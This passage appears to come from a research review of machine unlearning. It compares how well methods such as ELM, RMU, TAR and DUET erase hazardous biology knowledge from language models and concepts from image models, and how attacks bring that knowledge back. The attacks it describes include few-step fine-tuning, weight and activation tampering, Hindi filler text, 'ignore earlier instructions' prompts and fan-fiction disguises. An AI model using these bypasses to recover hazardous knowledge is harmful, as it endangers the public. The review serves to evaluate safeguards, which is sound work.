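For biology this gives (42.2 − 29.7) / (64.4 − 29.7), or 36%, and for cybersecurity 13%. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but with difficulty. They don't give the learning rate or number of training steps for this test, so it is hard to tell how much retraining these figures took.

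### Eleven attacks on eight methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), including Gandikota, got a very different result in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They erased hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods and attacked 65 versions of the model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or activations, removing some of its weights, or fine-tuning it. Each attack had to work for every question, so it could not succeed by forcing the answer to one particular question.

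The table shows the best version from each method. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy on the biology quiz.

| Method | After erasure (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | Chat ability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
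| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

GradDiff trains the model in reverse on forget text and normally on retain text. RR turns the activations for the erased subject towards unrelated directions. LAT trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its activations, and PB&J edits the model with projections that harm the forget text most. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during erasure.

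Che and colleagues rated each method by how much of the knowledge it removed minus the damage to other abilities, so a perfect erasure would score 1. Before the attacks, ELM had one of the best scores, 0.95, just behind RR at 0.96. But the attacks recovered more knowledge from ELM than from any other method. The best prompt attack recovered 30% of what ELM had removed, and the best tampering attack recovered all of it. Part of the gain from prompts may not be recovery, since a good prompt also raised the unedited model's score by five points.

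TAR was the only method to resist tampering, but it left a model that could hardly hold a conversation.

The successful attacks took little effort. Che and colleagues state that their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix lists runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The model could hardly have learned the hazardous material from those passages. By comparison, one of the prompt searches had to run the model at least 5,120 times.

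A developer who keeps a model's weights private can also use fine-tuning to estimate, with some caution, what undiscovered prompts might bring back. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

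### Why the results for ELM disagree

The two teams' use of different models probably explains little of the gap in their results. Li and colleagues, who compared ELM with their own dual-constrained erasure method in 2026, also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they retrained the erased model on a random fifth of the forget text, biology accuracy rose only from 32.2% to 41.2%, while cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.2% to 38.5%. On two Qwen models, which give more independent evidence, biology accuracy rose by five and eight points.

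The versions of ELM also differed. Che and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 and 1,600 forget passages, while Gandikota and colleagues used rank 4 and 5,000 shorter passages for biology. These differences may have affected how easily the knowledge came back. But Che and colleagues' version was still effective, lowering Llama's biology score to 24%, compared with 32.2% in the original paper.

The difference between the attacks most likely explains the gap. Che and colleagues report the most successful of several runs, some of which trained all the weights, with learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0001. Li and colleagues used a single setup with a learning rate of 0.00001 and trained adapters on only two matrices in each attention layer. One strong attack that succeeds shows that the knowledge can be recovered, even if milder attacks fail, so the 71% matters more than the 41% or 42% to anyone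 deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

The same caution applies to the two methods that did best in the mild test, because neither faced a stronger attack there. Llama's biology score rose only from 31.9% to 32.5% with the method by Li and colleagues, and from 32.4% to 33.4% with a rival called CIR. It also seems odd that Llama scored 59.6% in cybersecurity after reversed training and then retraining, well above the 46.7% that Gandikota and colleagues give for the unedited model.

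### Recovery through the prompt alone

Some of the knowledge ELM erases can be recovered without access to the weights. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave the biology quiz to models edited with eight erasure methods and varied only the wording around the questions. Adding irrelevant filler text in Hindi raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B edited with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%. The unedited model scored 66.5%, so the filler restored about three quarters of the accuracy ELM had removed. Mistral and Llama 3 models edited with ELM also regained some accuracy. None of the other methods showed a comparable change.

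With the filler text in front of the questions, linear probes also found the right answers in the activations of the model erased with ELM. The earlier result, in which probes found almost nothing, therefore held only for questions in their usual form. Probes still found nothing in the model erased with RMU.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi breaks into tokens may disrupt the model's learned suppression. Another possible explanation is that ELM changes a few early layers and trains them on English passages, so an unusual context could stop those layers from suppressing the knowledge while later layers still supply the facts. The language of the question itself does not seem to matter, since Che and colleagues found that translating the questions consistently failed to bring the knowledge back.

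The test also showed that RMU's low score comes partly from failing to answer in the right format. Only 40% of its answers were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave the remaining answers 25% credit, as if they were random guesses, which brought the overall score down to about 30%. ELM gave a valid letter 90% of the time.

### Prompted teachers under attack

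DUET trains a student model to start its answers as if it had been instructed to forget Harry Potter. Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompting the model to ignore earlier instructions would undo this. The table shows how much the models' answers to 500 questions overlap with the correct answers.

| Model | Without the attack (%) | With the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.0 | 40.6 |
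| Unedited, with the instruction to forget | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The result confirms that distillation fixes the main weakness of the prompted teacher. But the test is easy for DUET, because the student's prompt contains no instruction for the attack to cancel.

DUET did less well when Zhong and colleagues disguised 100 questions as academic research or fan fiction. Another language model judged that these attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time against DUET, compared with 37.5% for FLAT, which trains the model to give a stock reply, and 39.8% for reversed training. Of the four methods tested, DUET was the most resistant to the fan fiction questions, but FLAT and reversed training both did better than DUET on the academic ones. Zhong and colleagues give no rate for the unedited model, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the original knowledge came back.

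The erasure did carry over to a different kind of task. When Zhong and colleagues asked the models to continue Harry Potter passages instead of answering questions, DUET scored 7.1%, compared with 26.5% for the unedited model. But its score on unrelated passages also fell, from 65.8% to 55.3%.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attacked several methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and try to recognise forbidden questions. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and questions about invented authors. Under attack, the share of questions recognised fell from 71% to 49% with a plain instruction, and from 77% to 32% with examples in the prompt. It stayed at about 95% for two methods that use a separate filter. A filter can therefore protect a model against prompts, but not once the model's weights are public.

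Zhong and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, the attack that restored the most knowledge in ELM. DUET may well be vulnerable to it, because it trains only the first token of each answer and nothing in its loss specifically removes the facts that would come after that token.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

If a model answers correctly after retraining on the erased material, it may have recovered the knowledge or learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these cases. They divide the erased facts into groups, so that the facts in one group can't be inferred from those in another. After erasure, they retrain the model on one group and test it on another. If the model regains facts that were not in the retraining data, they must still have been in its weights.

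For knowledge that models had learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before erasure. Deeb and Roger concluded that the methods mostly make information harder to reach. They also found signs that when a model learned the facts through separate fine-tuning, erasure looks more robust than it is. This casts doubt on results from TOFU, because a model can learn about TOFU's invented authors only through such fine-tuning.

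*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeats the test with newer methods, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the other 20%. One set of questions covers the dates of twentieth-century events, where knowing the year of one event is almost no help in working out the year of another.

| Facts | Method | After erasure (%) | After retraining on other facts (%) |
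|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Dates of events | RMU with CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| Hazardous biology | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Hazardous biology | RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| Hazardous biology | RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 |

CIR removes from each training update the directions that many kinds of text share, so that erasure acts on what is specific to the subject. It kept most of the dates erased but made little difference in biology. Adding MCU, which targets the minor components of the model's internal representations, cut the gain in biology from about 20 points to 7. This combination also preserved general knowledge much better than RMU alone, with an MMLU score of 63.5% compared with 45.5%.

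A low score after erasure does not reliably predict a low score after retraining. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining regained the most points. RMU on Zephyr-7B, for example, started close to chance and regained 28 points. But a rise in the score does not always mean that the erased knowledge has returned. Retraining partly repaired the whole of one Zephyr model that had been badly damaged by reversed training, raising its score on the forbidden questions by 17 points and its accuracy on general questions from 26% to 55%.

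Even unrelated training can bring back some erased knowledge. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) finds that ordinary instruction tuning does this, and that recovery increases with the share of erased material in the training data. In the tests of EMBER, the method that edits token embeddings, much of what RMU had erased came back after training on paragraphs that discussed the concept without giving the answers.

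Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on individual weights. For an erased answer y to a question x, they estimate the contribution of each weight θ_i as

A_i = θ_i × ∂ log P(y|x) / ∂θ_i

A positive A_i means the weight makes the answer more likely. Erasure could shrink these contributions, but training can also take a shortcut by turning other weights into suppressors, which make the answer less likely. The original contributions then stay in place, and any later training that disturbs the suppressors brings the answer back.

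Their method therefore reduces updates to weights whose A_i is zero or negative to about a twentieth of their normal size. They tested this rule on Qwen2.5-3B in a separate task where the model learned to refuse harmful requests. Before retraining, the model refused about 91% of requests with or without the rule. After retraining, it refused 88.6% with the rule and 81.2% without it. This supports the explanation, though only for refusals, and a suppressed refusal may not work the same way as a suppressed fact.

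### Training a fresh student

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), ELM and DUET all train a copy of the original model towards a better-behaved target. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) investigates what would happen if that target were perfect.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model of the same size only on English, so its predictions were the ideal target for erasing Korean. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the English-only model on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between their predictions was close to zero.

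The two models now behaved almost identically, but when both were retrained on Korean, the copy relearned the language quickly and the English-only model learned it much more slowly. Lee and colleagues also trained a student with random starting weights on the same target, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where they set out to erase multiplication and division.

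This experiment includes a control that the image tests lacked, a model that never had the knowledge and gets the same retraining. It also shows that a student that starts as a copy of the original model can match a self-conditioned target and still keep the knowledge in its weights, however well the target describes a model without that knowledge.

In practice, nobody has a perfect target for hazardous biology, so Lee and colleagues erased the unwanted skills with three existing methods and distilled each erased model into a fresh student. The methods were GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens. In every case the student relearned the skills more slowly than its teacher, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student learns only from its teacher's predictions, so a skill that never shows in those predictions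 is unlikely to pass to it.

The teacher still has to be good. In arithmetic, RMU's teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the erased problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt's teacher. RMU's student was also the least robust. Lee and colleagues did not use ELM as a teacher, so it is still unknown whether a fresh student would fix ELM's weakness.

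A fresh student is expensive because it has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the erased model's weights instead of discarding them:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_erased + α β N

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to remove, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the weights stay as they are, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 plus a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student's behaviour, using the erased model as the teacher.

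At its strongest setting, this method (UNDO) was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues report that it also made erasure more robust on WMDP. UNDO still requires close to the computation needed to train a new model, whereas ELM trains only a small adapter. But developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and they could erase the unwanted knowledge first.

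### Comparing recovery in images and text

The table compares the main results for image and language models, grouped by what the tester can change. Image scores are the share of pictures in which a classifier found the concept, and text scores are accuracy on the four-option biology quiz. Each arrow points from the score after erasure to the score after the attack.

| Access | Image models | Language models |
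|---|---|---|
| Input search | ESD: 0.2% → 60.1% with a learned word vector (unedited: 77.9%) | ELM: 24% → 38% with the best prompt attack (unedited: 70%); about 30% → 57.3% with filler text (unedited: 66.5%) |
| Internal states | ESD-x: 3.6% → 37.8% when it finished a picture started by the unedited model | ELM: probes found the answers once filler text came before the question |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Erased objects: 19.2% → 99.0% for ESD, 2.3% → 3.0% for UCE | RMU: some recovery after instruction tuning |
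| Targeted fine-tuning | Van Gogh's style: back in more than 80% of images for five of six methods | ELM: 29.7% → 42.2%, 32.2% → 41.2% and 24% → 71% in three separate studies |

The numbers in a row are not directly comparable. A classifier finds a church only if the model has drawn one, which an erased model rarely does by chance. The quiz is multiple choice, so a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. The quiz also covers hundreds of separate facts, so a partial recovery could mean that the model has fully regained some of them or weakly regained many.

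A learned vector recovered 77% of what ESD had removed, and filler text recovered about 75% of what ELM had removed. Using shares accounts for the difference in scale, but the similarity is misleading because the tests measure different things and gave the attacker very different help. The vector was learned from pictures of the concept and did not have to correspond to any real word. The nearest equivalent in text is the embedding attack by Che and colleagues, who plot ELM's result but don't give the number.

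Prompts made of ordinary tokens allow a somewhat fairer comparison. Adversarial prompts recovered about a fifth of what the two ESD variants had removed, while the best prompt attack by Che and colleagues recovered 30% for ELM. On this evidence, ELM is no harder to bypass with typed prompts than ESD, and may be easier, given the filler text.

The results for internal states can't be used to rank image and language models, because the tests differ. Starting a picture with the unedited model gives the erased model part of the concept. A probe adds no information to the language model, but it only reads an answer from the activations and does not make the model produce it.

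Targeted fine-tuning gives similar results in one respect, since nearly complete recovery takes little training in both images and text. It took 100 steps with one picture each in images and at most 50 steps in text, both tiny compared with the original training. Some of the gain in either case could be new learning, though, so the tests by Deeb and Roger and by Lee and colleagues are stronger evidence of retained knowledge.

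Fine-tuning on unrelated data would make the best comparison, since the data contains nothing about the erased concept in either case, but there is no figure for ELM to compare with ESD's. Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The models this affected tended to be the ones that were also vulnerable to simple prompt attacks, and the pattern differed from fine-tuning on biology. Unrelated text may therefore expose only the weaker erasures in language models, whereas a few pictures of trout and roses were enough to bring back ships and birds in an image model.
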